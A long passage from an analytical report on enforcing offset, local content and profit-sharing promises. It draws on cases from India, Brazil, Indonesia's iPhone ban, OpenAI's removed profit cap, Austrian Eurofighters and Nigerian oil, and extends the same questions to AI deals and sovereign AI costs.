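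Outsiders can check the language pledge more easily, at least in part. They cannot watch a company's internal testing, but a university in Nairobi can put the same Swahili questions to each new version of a model and publish the scores. If the scores improve, Swahili speakers have gained something, whether or not the pledge caused it. The university will also know if the scores stay flat while the company reports more testing. The check costs little and needs no permission from the developer, but it works only if the model is on sale in Kenya and someone recorded the first scores before the improvements began.

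## What happens when a promise is not kept

When officials find that a supplier has fallen short, the government has to decide whether to fine it, extend the deadline or take no action. The supplier usually decides much earlier whether to deliver, by comparing the cost of delivering with the cost of failing.

### The supplier's choice

Let k be what it costs the supplier to deliver one unit of benefit, after subtracting any income it gets back. With a multiplier of m, that unit earns m units of credit, so each unit of credit costs k/m. If the supplier fails, it pays a penalty p on each unit of shortfall and suffers other losses r, such as future sales it will not win. A supplier that cares only about money delivers only if:

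**k/m ≤ p + r**

India can fine a supplier 5 percent of the unmet obligation. If a training project costs the supplier 20 for every 100 of credit before any multiplier, and failure has no other consequences, the supplier saves 15 by cancelling the training and paying the fine of 5. India's highest multiplier, four, cuts the cost of delivery to 5, the same as the fine.

At that multiplier, though, India gets only 25 worth of training for 100 of credit. A fine of 20 would also make the two options equal, and India would get the full 100.

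Under the rule, a small fine should secure only the cheapest promises. A supplier that already buys brackets from a workshop in Bengaluru has a k close to zero and will deliver regardless of the fine. Teaching an Indian laboratory to design an engine is expensive, so a fine of 5 percent gives a supplier little reason to do it. This fits the Indian audit, in which purchases made up 90 percent of planned offsets.

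The relevant p is the fine a supplier expects to pay, so if the government collects only half the time, India's 5 becomes 2.5. But India's 2012 guidelines carry the unmet part into later years, when the ministry can fine the supplier for it again, up to a total of 20 percent of the whole obligation while the main contract runs. Four fines of 5 would cost as much as the training project, although the supplier would pay them over several years and might hope that the policy changed in the meantime.

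India's Public Accounts Committee noted in July 2026 that delays had continued despite the penalty. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, the committee recommended an indemnity clause and linking the offset to the supplier's performance of the main purchase contract. The ministry could make that link by holding back part of the price. On a $1 billion contract with a 30 percent obligation, a supplier that delivers no offsets owes a fine of $15 million. If the ministry also kept the last 5 percent of the purchase price, the supplier would lose another $50 million. The total of $65 million is about $22 for every $100 of obligation, which would make the training project cheaper than defaulting.

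### Fines on paper and in practice

Goodman compared the rules of 14 countries that buy American arms and found that governments commonly set the fine at 5 to 10 percent of the outstanding obligation. Even at 10 percent, the supplier in the example would be better off breaking its promise. What governments do in practice varies more than their rules do.

| Country | Penalty in the rules | What the government does |
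|---|---|---|
| India | 5 percent of the shortfall | Fines companies regularly |
| Malaysia | Within the usual 5 to 10 percent | Prefers to settle |
| Taiwan | Penalties for breach | Prefers to settle |
| United Kingdom | Apparently none | Refuses to work with the company in future |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | No sign of any | No sign of fines |

Goodman could not find enough information to judge enforcement in five of the 14 countries. He calls India's approach aggressive, but the fines can be small. In 2021 the Indian press reported that the defence ministry had fined MBDA, the missile maker in the Rafale deal, less than €1 million for missing its offset targets. MBDA paid and lodged a protest.

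Britain's approach relies entirely on the threat of losing future contracts. That threat can be much stronger than a fine if the company expects to bid for more British work and Britain has another supplier to turn to. A company that has just sold Britain the only submarine design it will buy for thirty years may have little to fear, because the government will still need that company.

In 2016 the UAE temporarily let suppliers settle some of their obligations in cash, which was supposed to go to Emirati companies. According to leaked emails cited by Goodman and published by The Intercept in 2017, $20 million of this money reached the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, through another think tank in Abu Dhabi. Cash settlements avoid arguments about whether a factory is real, but a government that accepts cash has to show where the money went.

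### Why governments rarely collect

A defence ministry that still needs a supplier's spare parts has little to gain from fining it. Suppose the supplier is $100 million short on its offsets and the fine is $5 million. If a dispute over the fine delays engine parts and grounds a few aircraft for a month, the ministry may lose more than it collects. The air force would bear the delay, and the fine would probably go to the treasury.

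Ministers also have political reasons to avoid fining a supplier. A fine would force a minister who announced 10,000 jobs at the signing to admit that they never arrived. Extending the deadline or accepting a generous valuation of another project lets the minister keep claiming success, and the supplier will readily agree to either.

Disputes are expensive and uncertain, particularly when the government has also made mistakes. A supplier in India can point to claims that officials left unread for years and to rules that changed six times. If arbitration costs the ministry $3 million and it has an even chance of winning $5 million, it expects to lose $500,000. Low fines therefore give the supplier little reason to deliver and the government little reason to pursue a claim.

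Companies resist larger penalties because of the effect on their accounts. Goodman quotes a trade executive who told a 2008 conference that his industry probably had billions of dollars of offset obligations, none of them on its balance sheets, because "no auditor knows what to do with an offset". He said that performance bonds and penalty clauses would put the obligations on the books and alarm investors, and that some companies had recently refused to accept that.

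Governments are sometimes right not to enforce a promise. If the market for a product has collapsed since the supplier promised to build a factory for it, enforcing the promise produces an idle factory. Accepting something more useful instead is sensible, provided it costs the supplier about as much as the factory would have.

### Brazil's oil fines

Brazil set its fines for oil companies at more than ten times India's rate. Under most contracts that the petroleum regulator, the ANP, awarded between 2005 and 2015, a company that missed its local content percentage owed 60 percent of the missing value. If it missed 65 percent or more of its commitment, the rate rose towards 100 percent. A company that promised to buy 1 billion reais of Brazilian goods and services but bought only 700 million would owe 180 million reais on the missing 300 million. Paying the fine was therefore cheaper than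 buying locally only if Brazilian suppliers charged far more than foreign ones.

The fines could be effective only if Brazilian firms were able to do the work. After 2014, a corruption investigation into Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, crippled many of the contractors and shipyards that the policy relied on. Late equipment also delays oil production. A production ship that handles 180,000 barrels a day brings in $9 million a day at $50 a barrel, so waiting a year for a local shipyard can cost more than the fine.

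The contracts let a company ask the ANP for a waiver if no Brazilian supplier existed, if local prices or delivery times were excessive, or if a newer technology was available only abroad. The consortium developing Libra, a giant offshore field, requested a waiver for its first large production ship, arguing that the Brazilian bids were about 40 percent above international prices. Brazil's shipbuilders fought the request in court. The ANP granted part of it in 2017, a contractor converted the ship's hull in China, and the ship began producing oil in 2022.

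By then the government had relaxed the rules for everyone. For deepwater fields, the older contracts required at least 37 percent local content in exploration and 55 percent in development. From 2017, new contracts required 18 percent in exploration and 25 to 40 percent in different parts of development. The fines fell to between 40 and 75 percent of the value of the missing local content. New contracts no longer allowed waivers, which was reasonable now that companies could meet the percentages. In 2018 the ANP let companies with older contracts switch to lower percentages.

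Brazil's oil regulator issued fines worth hundreds of millions of reais in total. Since 2021 companies have been able to convert some of them into commitments to spend more on Brazilian goods and services, and Petrobras has done so. A law of December 2024 lets a company use surplus local content from one field to cover a shortfall on another. At the end of 2023, however, the government raised the minimum local content for exploration in new contracts to 30 percent.

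The decision rule leaves out the oil companies' lobbying of the government to change k, m and p. A large fine makes that lobbying worthwhile. The companies had a reasonable argument, since no fine can make a bankrupt shipyard build a ship. But local content had counted for a fifth of a bidder's score in the older auctions, so a company that won by promising 60 percent and later switched to a lower figure gained an advantage over a rival that had honestly offered less. If an auction rewards a promise, its rules need to protect the losing bidders when the winner asks to change it.

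### Indonesia's iPhone ban

In October 2024, Indonesia stopped Apple from selling the iPhone 16, a much stronger sanction than a fine. Apple had not fully kept its promise to fund academies that train app developers, according to Asia News Network's *Indonesia, Apple agree to lift iPhone 16 sales ban*. If Apple would have sold a million iPhone 16s in Indonesia in a year at a profit of $200 each (both figures are invented), the ban put $200 million at risk over a shortfall of less than $15 million. The government needed no arbitration, because it only had to withhold a certificate. It also didn't depend on Apple for spare parts, as a government that has bought aircraft depends on the manufacturer.

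Apple raised its offer quickly:

| Date | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $10 million | A factory for accessories and components |
| Later in November 2024 | Almost $100 million over two years | A larger offer, which the industry ministry rejected |
| January 2025 | $1 billion | A plant on the island of Batam to make AirTag tracking devices |
| February 2025 | $150 million | The Batam plant as described in the signed memorandum |
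| March 2025 | More than $300 million | Apple's whole investment plan |

Fortune (2024) reported the first two offers, citing Bloomberg. The $1 billion pledge did not end the ban, because the industry ministry held that an AirTag is an accessory, not part of a phone, as Fortune (2025) reported. The ministry also put the real investment in the plant at $200 million, a fifth of the headline figure, according to *Kemenperin investasi pabrik AirTag Apple tak sampai 1 miliar dolar AS*, from Indonesia's state news agency, Antara. The memorandum the two sides signed on 26 February covers 2025 to 2028. It adds an accessories factory in Bandung and a commitment to a research centre, according to Fortune's *Apple tries to end Indonesia's iPhone ban* (2025).

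Indonesia did well to value the plant before accepting it, which South Africa's trade department often failed to do. But it also changed what it would accept. Until the iPhone 16, the government had let Apple use its academies to meet the content rule, as Fortune notes. Officials can use the threat of a ban to enforce an old promise or to extract a new one, and Apple faced both at once. A smaller company might decide not to do business in a country that does this.

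Apple had paid off the old shortfall, which the ministry put at $10 million, by 16 December 2024, more than two months before the memorandum. The government trusted Apple more with the new promises, letting the iPhone 16 go on sale on 11 April 2025 (MacRumors, *iPhone 16 to Launch in Indonesia on April 11*, 2025) while the Batam plant was still being prepared. In January, the investment minister had said that workers were levelling the site and that the plant would be ready in February 2026 (The Jakarta Post, *Apple has begun work on AirTag factory in Batam, minister says*, 2025). The local development agency confirmed in July 2025 that construction of the first phase had begun, with a Chinese manufacturer, Luxsan Precision, in charge (Batam News Asia, *Apple Moves In*, 2025).

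The industry ministry said on 31 July 2025 that the memorandum was on track and the plant was due in early 2026, according to VOI's *The Ministry Of Industry Ensures That Apple's AirTag Factory Investment Continues*. The research centre was still only planned. The article puts the plant's value at $1 billion, although the ministry had cut that figure to $200 million six months earlier.

Apple needs a new certificate for each new phone, so Indonesia regains its bargaining power every year. By September 2026 the iPhone 18 Pro, the iPhone 18 Pro Max and the folding iPhone Duo all had certificates for 40 percent local content, according to CNN Indonesia's *Kantongi TKDN, Kapan iPhone Duo hingga 18 Pro Max Rilis di Indonesia?* (2026). A company can earn local content credit by committing to an investment plan, so the certificates do not prove that the Batam plant opened on time or that anyone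 in Indonesia has learned to design electronics. When Apple applies next year, the ministry could ask for the plant's output and the number of researchers at work.

Indonesia may lose this power if its trade agreement with the United States takes effect. The industry ministry argued in July 2025 that local content rules would still apply to iPhones, because Apple makes them outside America. That argument might work if the agreement exempted only American goods, but the signed text in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) exempts "U.S. companies and U.S. goods".

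The agreement also forbids Indonesia to "enforce any undertaking" that makes an American company hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. This would apply to AI developers as well as phone makers. The ban does not cover government procurement, so Indonesia could still ask for technology when its ministries are the buyers. In March 2026, Indonesia put off ratifying the agreement after Washington opened new trade investigations (Juwita, 2026, *Indonesia puts off ratifying ART as US opens trade probes*). The law firm DFDL still treated ratification as unresolved after April 2026 (*US Indonesia Trade Deal*).

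### Promises to share the proceeds of AI

A promise to share money is the hardest kind to secure under the supplier's decision rule. A company can sometimes meet an offset with purchases it would have made anyway, but giving away a dollar costs it close to a dollar. Unless p + r is close to a dollar, the company gains by breaking the promise. A fine of 5 or 10 percent would be almost useless, so the promise has to be enforceable like a debt, with someone able to collect the full amount.

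The best-known proposal of this kind is the windfall clause. Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues set it out in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from what was then the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. An AI company would make a binding commitment, before it became extremely profitable, to give away a share of any profits beyond a very high threshold. The report measures profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and offers an illustrative schedule that works like income tax bands:

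| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of that band the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 percent | 0 percent |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

If gross world product is $100 trillion, the first threshold is $100 billion and the second is $1 trillion. A company with a profit of $500 billion would give 1 percent of the $400 billion above the first threshold, or $4 billion. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would give $9 billion on its profit between the two thresholds and $200 billion on its profit above the second, for a total of $209 billion. No company has ever made a profit of $1 trillion in a year, so a signatory today would expect to pay little or nothing.

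O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing a windfall clause would win a company goodwill from the public and its employees and lower the risk of hostile regulation, at a small expected cost. Because that cost is small, signing is weak evidence that the company will pay. If the windfall comes, the cost of keeping the promise rises from almost nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars. By then the company may have enough bargaining power to renegotiate, as Vernon's mining companies had before they dug the mine. It could also lower its reported profit by reinvesting the money or booking it in an affiliate that never signed.

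Enforcing the clause therefore depends on who has the right to sue and whether they have the means to do so. A promise would be easier to enforce if that right belonged to a separate trust with its own lawyers, access to audited accounts and a claim on the company's shares than if it appeared only in a mission statement.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI came closer than any other leading developer to putting such a promise into its legal structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Dennis and colleagues point out that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in its 2018 charter. In 2019 it created a company that could take outside investment but capped what investors could earn. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, and OpenAI said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company.

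OpenAI removed the caps in the restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, an American legal form whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and its investors now hold ordinary shares. OpenAI gave two reasons. In December 2024 it said that it needed far more capital than it had imagined and that people investing that much wanted conventional equity. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most tasks), but "doesn't in a world of many great AGI companies".

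SoftBank, the Japanese group that led OpenAI's 2025 funding round, could have cut its investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. Keeping the profit cap could therefore have cost OpenAI billions of dollars, while no contract with the public set a penalty for removing it.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation said it would commit $25 billion, initially to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI.

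Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI ever pays its owners. Suppose the old caps had limited investors to $100 billion in total (an invented figure). The foundation would then have received everything above $100 billion, whereas its new stake gives it 26 percent of all payouts. The two amounts are equal when total payouts reach about $135 billion. If the company pays out $100 billion, the foundation now gets $26 billion instead of nothing. If it pays out $1 trillion, the foundation gets $260 billion instead of $900 billion. The warrant would close some of that gap, and new share issues will widen it by shrinking the 26 percent.

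Altman argues that a single dominant company, the case in which the cap mattered most, has become unlikely. If he is right, the foundation gave up little, but the cap would also rarely have limited what investors earned, so they should not have minded it much. They did have other reasons to dislike it, since capped stakes are hard to value and to sell on a stock market. Still, the public lost its claim to most of the money in the very outcome the windfall clause is meant to cover.

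OpenAI could not restructure without two attorneys general, the state officials who supervise charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based, chose not to oppose the plan after obtaining conditions. Under these conditions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance. Both officials also kept their ordinary power to go to court if the foundation misuses charitable assets. The conditions do not restore the cap or specify how much the foundation must give away, to whom or in which countries.

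Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, asked a federal court in California to undo the change. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. Ruwitch (2026) reports that Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest corporate backer, to pay the foundation up to $150 billion, Altman and Brockman to be removed, and the for-profit company to be dismantled.

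On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine found, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had sued in 2024, four years after his last contribution. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises to him.

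Time limits on lawsuits are a particular danger for promises about AI proceeds, because the first payment may come decades after the promise is signed. A company can change its structure long before any money is due, and a claimant who waits to see whether the windfall arrives may lose the right to sue. Most of the people the promise is meant for could not sue at all. Musk could argue a personal claim as a donor, but American law leaves the enforcement of charitable purposes mainly to attorneys general. A health ministry in Kenya that expected a share of OpenAI's gains would have to persuade an official in Delaware or California to act for it.

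## Who pays and who gains

A country's taxpayers or electricity customers may end up covering much of the cost of offsets and local content, because suppliers try to add it to their prices. Governments often present these arrangements as gifts from the supplier, since the supplier pays for the factory or the training course. Some of the money reaches new factories and trained workers, but some goes to people who contribute only their signature or family connections.

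### How suppliers recover the cost

Suppose two manufacturers can each build a fleet of aircraft for $900 million, and competition pushes the price close to that. The ministry then demands offsets, which would cost one manufacturer $20 million and the other $50 million. The second can no longer bid below $950 million without losing money, so the first wins by bidding just under that. The ministry pays nearly $50 million more, and the winner spends $20 million on offsets and keeps the rest. The price increase depends on what the offsets would have cost the losing bidder, which may be far more than they cost the winner.

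A supplier bears the cost of offsets only when it cannot raise its price. For example, a sole bidder that already charges the most the ministry can afford has to pay for them out of its profit.

The manufacturer may still recover the cost of the offset later through parts and overhauls, which often only it can provide. If a support contract is worth $40 million a year, a price rise of about 4 percent recovers $50 million over 30 years, ignoring interest. The ministry would struggle to notice because it has no rival quote for comparison.

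Alec Erwin, the South African trade minister who dropped the one-to-one credit rule in the 1999 arms deal, defended that decision in a statement to the Seriti commission, quoted by Holden. He said a supplier would put at most "the economic rent of being the equipment supplier" into offsets, meaning the extra profit it made from winning the order. If the government pushed for more, he argued, the supplier would look for ways to raise the price "over the lifecycle of the equipment".

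Erwin was describing a real risk, but South Africa had already signed the contracts when he dropped the rule. Fixing the price of parts and maintenance in those contracts would have protected the country better against later increases. Only the bidders know how much of the cost of offsets they included in their prices. If they included the full cost, South Africa paid for investment that it then excused them from making. They may have included little if they expected lenient treatment from the start.

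A ministry can estimate the cost of offsets by asking each bidder for one price with offsets and one without. Bidders may not answer honestly. Goodman reports that Oman, South Korea and the UAE have all complained about arms companies hiding offset costs in their proposals.

### What local content added to Indian solar power

Between 2014 and 2017, India auctioned contracts for solar power. Some auctions required developers to use Indian-made components, while others let them buy from anywhere. *Can late-comer countries catch up in solar PV manufacturing?* (Probst, Anatolitis and colleagues, 2020) compares 28 of these auctions. Companies could bid in both kinds, many did, and the projects were in similar areas, so the difference in cost between otherwise similar projects is a reasonable measure of what the local content rule cost.

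Power from projects under the local content rule cost about 6 percent more per kilowatt-hour, or $69 million to $88 million for each gigawatt built. Indian panels were about 14 percent more expensive than imported ones, but the price of power rose less because land, frames, wiring and labour cost roughly the same with or without the rule. Projects under the rule were as likely to go ahead as the others, so it raised the price without causing extra delays.

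pv magazine's *Local content requirement costs for large scale PV in India* (2020) reports that researchers concluded Indian panel makers had not used their protection to raise prices, because the 14 percent price gap stayed the same from 2014 to 2017. The researchers also took the falling price of Indian panels as evidence that domestic firms had cut costs through experience. But the price of imported panels fell by the same proportion, about 60 percent. Indian makers may have benefited mainly from cheaper materials and machinery, as manufacturers everywhere did, and they did not close the gap with foreign rivals.

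Three years is too short to judge whether the rule's benefits exceeded its costs. Indian companies filed more solar patents and installed more manufacturing capacity, but they did not increase their share of the domestic market or begin to export. The rule did not last, because the United States won a WTO case against it in 2016. Companies also chose which auctions to enter, which weakens the comparison. If the developers in the restricted auctions were those with the best access to Indian panels, a rule covering every project would have cost more than 6 percent.

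### South Africa's renewable energy premium

South Africa has no such comparison, because its renewable energy auctions applied local content rules to every bidder. Kaziboni and Stern (2020) interviewed European companies instead and conclude, in *The impact of local content policies on EU exports and investment*, that the rules raised the sector's production costs by at least 10 percent. The table lists answers from some of the nine renewable energy companies they interviewed.

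| Company | Reported increase in cost | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Project developer | 25 to 30 percent, of which local content may be 10 | Partly the power producer |
| Engineering contractor A | 15 to 20 percent | The power producer |
| Engineering contractor B | 15 to 20 percent | The contractor |
| Equipment maker | 40 percent | Partly the power producer |
| Component supplier | 18 to 40 percent | Partly the equipment maker |
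| Maintenance company | None, as the rule covers only construction | Nobody |

Who paid depended largely on competition. Price counted for 70 percent of a bid's score, so power producers resisted price increases and their suppliers accepted lower profits. Where only a few local factories made a component, they could charge more and the buyer had to pay.

These numbers are much weaker evidence than the Indian ones. A project funded by the EU commissioned the study, the companies had an interest in looser rules, and nobody checked their estimates against invoices. Several answers also combine the cost of local content with other costs. The developer blamed most of its increase on keeping foreign experts in the country longer than planned, and contractor B included the cost of complying with South Africa's rules on black ownership and economic empowerment.

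*Localisation Barriers to Trade* puts the value of the 92 projects that South Africa contracted over four rounds at 193 billion rand ($20.5 billion). If the 10 percent figure were right and applied to every project, the premium would make up about 17.5 billion rand ($1.9 billion) of that.

Price trends don't show whether local content rules made solar power more expensive, because solar panels became much cheaper worldwide while the rules became stricter. The local content in solar bids rose from 38.4 percent in the first round to 53.8 percent in the third. *Managing tradeoffs in green industrial policies* (Matsuo and Schmidt, 2019) reports that average solar bids fell by 75 percent between the first and fourth rounds.

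A comparison with Mexico, which chose its winners on price alone, does not show how much local content rules add to the cost of power either. Mexican developers could sell generating capacity and clean energy certificates as well as electricity, and use the extra income to lower their bids for power. Matsuo and Schmidt also found that many of Mexico's first-round projects were still not operating when they were due in 2018. Those projects' low bids are therefore a poor guide to the cost of power.

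The cost of local content also depends on the product. One manufacturer outside renewable energy said that making its standard parts in South Africa had cut their cost by 30 percent, whereas making its specialised equipment there could raise costs by 60 percent. Some of South Africa's gains were losses for neighbouring countries. Kaziboni and Stern describe a leading PVC manufacturer that moved its factory from Botswana to South Africa just to comply with the rules.

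### Austria's Eurofighters

The premium for offsets is even harder to measure, because a ministry rarely buys the same aircraft both with and without them. One public figure comes from a fraud complaint in Austria. In 2003 Austria ordered 18 Eurofighter jets for about €1.96 billion, and the sellers promised offsets worth €4 billion. In 2017 the defence ministry accused Airbus and the Eurofighter consortium of hiding €183.4 million of offset costs in the price, which would be about 9 percent of it. Airbus denied any wrongdoing.

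If the ministry's figure was right, the sellers spent less than five cents per euro of offsets they promised. Offsets can be that cheap only if most of them are business that pays for itself, and some of that business would have happened anyway. Austria may therefore have paid the extra €183.4 million partly for orders that its companies would have won without the deal. But the figure came from one side of a dispute, and no court tested it at trial.

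Offsets can also hide payments to people who influence the award. A ministry can compare prices and test aircraft, but the value of a promised factory is a matter of judgment, so an official who favours one bidder can score its promises generously. In South Africa, offsets made up a third of the score. Brokers who arrange the projects can charge almost any fee, because nobody knows what the service should cost. Goodman adds that indirect offsets let officials and company agents steer money to nearly any domestic organisation, and that most American arms companies have no explicit policy against corruption in offsets.

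In the Austrian case, EADS (now Airbus) paid more than €100 million to Vector Aerospace, a London company whose stated job was to arrange offset business. Investigators in Austria and Germany suspected that some of the money was used for bribes. The investigations and related complaints had different outcomes, which accounts of the affair often conflate.

| Proceeding | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
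| Munich prosecutors | Bribery, and payments without proper controls | In 2018 Airbus paid €81.25 million over negligent supervision; prosecutors found no proof of bribery |
| Austrian defence ministry's complaint | Fraud over the price and the sellers' ability to deliver | A Vienna court closed the investigation in 2020 |
| American export-control case | Failure to report fees, commissions and political contributions on arms sales, including Austria's | Airbus settled in 2020 |

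The German settlement establishes that the company paid large sums without documented services in return, but not that anyone in Austria took a bribe. The American reporting rules cover ordinary sales commissions as well as political contributions, so breaking them is not proof of bribery either. The Vienna court closed the fraud case without explaining where Vector's money had gone. After more than fifteen years and three parliamentary inquiries, Austrians still do not know how much of it, if any, paid for real offset business.

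### Local partners and front companies

Local content rules create a different opening, because if a foreign company can work in a country only with a local partner, whoever chooses the partner controls something valuable. *Local content policies and corruption in the oil and gas industry* (Martini, 2014) describes an American oil company that entered a consortium with two Angolan firms to comply with Angola's rules. One firm's real owners turned out to include a minister of state and a former head of Sonangol, the state oil company responsible for the agreement. American authorities later closed their investigations of the oil company without bringing charges.

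Sometimes the local partner is a front company that signs the contract and collects a fee while the foreign company does all the work. Suppose a foreign contractor pays a Nigerian firm $5 million to put its name on a $100 million contract. The certificate might list a Nigerian contractor, but the fee is the only money certain to have stayed in Nigeria, and paying it did not train anyone.

The Nigerian public pays much of that fee. In Nigeria's traditional joint ventures with foreign oil companies, the state oil company has usually held 55 or 60 percent and paid the same share of the costs. At 60 percent, it would pay $3 million of the $5 million. The remaining $2 million would reduce the foreign partners' taxable profits, so the government would also collect less tax. Foreign companies therefore have less reason to resist an inflated contract than their share of the work suggests.

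Martini reports that Nigerian officials awarded supply contracts to shell companies, and that this raised costs and lengthened projects. At the time, companies could bid without revealing their real owners. Nigeria opened a public register of owners in 2023, which makes hidden stakes easier to find if companies fill it in honestly.

The 2010 law that created Nigeria's certification board also lets the petroleum minister waive its requirements. Some waivers are necessary because Nigerian yards cannot make certain equipment. But if buying locally would add $30 million to a project's cost, a waiver is worth up to $30 million to the oil company, and the minister can grant it without a competitive process. Stricter rules make waivers more valuable. Martini warns that such discretion invites corruption, especially when the criteria are secret. Publishing every application, with the reasons for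 the decision, would cost little.

Oil licences have produced the largest gains for insiders. In the 1990s Nigeria awarded fields to Nigerian companies to build up a domestic industry. In 1998 the petroleum minister, Dan Etete, awarded an offshore block called OPL 245 to a new company, Malabu. An English judge later found that Etete had a substantial stake in it. Shell and Eni agreed to pay about $1.3 billion for the block in 2011, and roughly $1.1 billion of this went through the Nigerian government to Malabu, which had not produced any oil from it. Italian prosecutors charged both oil companies with corruption over the purchase, and a Milan court acquitted them in 2021.

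### When a premium is worth paying

Some of the extra cost may be justified because it helps local manufacturers learn. New factories are usually less efficient than established ones, and they may never improve if nobody buys from them. But the premium is worthwhile only if later savings cover it. Suppose a country pays 6 percent more for one gigawatt of solar power, and its manufacturers then improve until their panels make power 2 percent cheaper than imported panels would. The country must build at least three more gigawatts at the lower price to break even, and more if it counts interest.

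The first evidence of progress would be a shrinking gap between local and imported prices. In India the gap did not shrink in three years, although that does not rule out later progress. Sales to customers who are free to buy elsewhere, such as export customers, would be stronger evidence, because those customers do not have to pay the premium. Indian manufacturers had not broken into export markets.

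The country must also keep ordering long enough for firms to use what they have learned. After South Africa's 2014 auction, the state utility Eskom said it had surplus generating capacity, and 27 projects waited until 2018, when the government directed Eskom to sign their contracts. Kaziboni and Stern report that unpredictable demand destroyed much of the local capacity that companies had built. Electricity customers had paid for the expensive early learning and then lost much of the later benefit. Matsuo and Schmidt, however, find that South African banks and contractors gained experience they could use elsewhere, so some of the premium was not wasted.

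Rents can also build companies, because the extra profit from a protected contract can pay for equipment and training that a bank would not finance. Niger Delta Petroleum, a Nigerian company, acquired a small field from Chevron around 2000 under the policy of giving Nigerian firms a place in the industry. It was producing oil by 2005 and later built a refinery beside the field. Malabu had the same kind of advantage but sold its licence. A government that wants to reward companies that develop their fields can require drilling by a fixed date and take back the licence if the company has not drilled.

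Reserving a share for local owners isn't always a sign of favouritism. South Africa's auctions required at least 12 percent black ownership and 2.5 percent ownership by local communities, to spread wealth that apartheid had denied to most of the population. The requirement was public and applied to every bidder. Local investors may contribute no engineering, but their stake, unlike a hidden one for a minister's relative, is meant to give a poor community income, and the public can check whether it does.

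An auditor could look at a company's payroll, machinery and accounts to tell whether it is learning or is a front. A contractor that receives $100 million and passes $95 million to a foreign firm is probably a front. One that passes on $80 million in the first year and $40 million in the fifth, while its own engineers do the rest of the work, is probably learning. The auditor should also check what happens to the company when the minister who favoured it leaves office. Losing every contract within a year would suggest that it had depended mainly on the minister's favour.

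### The same questions in AI deals

The local partner in an AI deal may be close to the officials who negotiate it. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42, the Emirati partner in the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, and is the UAE's national security adviser. This is normal where the ruling family runs both the government and many large companies, and it is not evidence of wrongdoing. But the same person may influence which foreign developers enter the country and benefit when they choose his company. A government with an independent auditor could have the auditor publish who owns the local partner and what the partner contributes.

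A front company would be easiest to hide in resale. Suppose a ministry buys 100,000 AI subscriptions at $20 a month, or $24 million a year, and must buy them through one approved local firm that adds a 25 percent markup. The firm receives $6 million a year. It may earn this by training teachers, answering questions in the local language and accepting payment in local currency, which protects the ministry from exchange rate changes. Or it may only forward the invoice. If the government approves several resellers and also lets the ministry buy directly, a firm that adds nothing will soon lose its customers.

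In data centres, much of the gain can go to whoever holds the land, the electricity connection or the tax exemption. A British property firm that gets a fast grid connection through an AI Growth Zone, for example, could charge a developer for it without building anything. The public gave up the connection, so a sensible condition would require the firm to return it if construction has not started by a set date.

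Ownership also affects the cost of a "sovereign" AI service, meaning one that a country controls. A local company might buy the building and put its name on the service while a foreign company supplies the chips, software and models. Local ownership would give the country some of the profits and perhaps control over its data, but the country could not keep the service running if the foreign company withdrew. A premium for independence is worth paying only if the local company can operate the service alone.

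### Estimates of what sovereign AI costs

Some governments want much more than a local partner. Computer Weekly's *Strict sovereign AI policies could cost APAC economies billions* reports what the consultancy Oxford Economics found when it modelled the cost of strict sovereignty rules in Asia and the Pacific. If governments required domestic ownership of everything from data centres to models, Japan would face $149.7 billion of additional direct costs between 2025 and 2035, and India $102.5 billion. That is about $15 billion a year for Japan, roughly a third of 1 percent of its economy, and $10 billion a year for India, roughly a quarter of 1 percent.

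The AI Adoption Initiative, which Computer Weekly describes as a global community of AI policy experts, commissioned the work. American cloud companies would benefit if governments accepted its conclusions, so the initiative's funding matters when judging the estimates. The estimates are also model projections for a policy that neither Japan nor India has adopted, whereas the Indian solar study measured a rule's effect on real auctions.

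Oxford Economics separately estimates that the strictest rules would delay firms' adoption of AI by three to five years, costing Japan more than $58.2 billion in lost productivity by 2035. Its managing director, Henry Worthington, told Computer Weekly that delays probably account for more of the loss in GDP than the cost of the infrastructure does. The infrastructure cost is much larger, at $149.7 billion, but money that Japan spends on its own data centres becomes income for Japanese builders, engineers and landowners, so much of that cost is not a loss to the economy as a whole. The two figures measure different things and should not be added together.

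Taxpayers and companies that use AI would pay the direct costs, and domestic owners of data centres would gain customers who could not go elsewhere. South Korea has had a mild version of this. Its security certification for cloud services protected domestic companies by keeping foreign providers out of most government work, though the country has recently begun to open some contracts to them.

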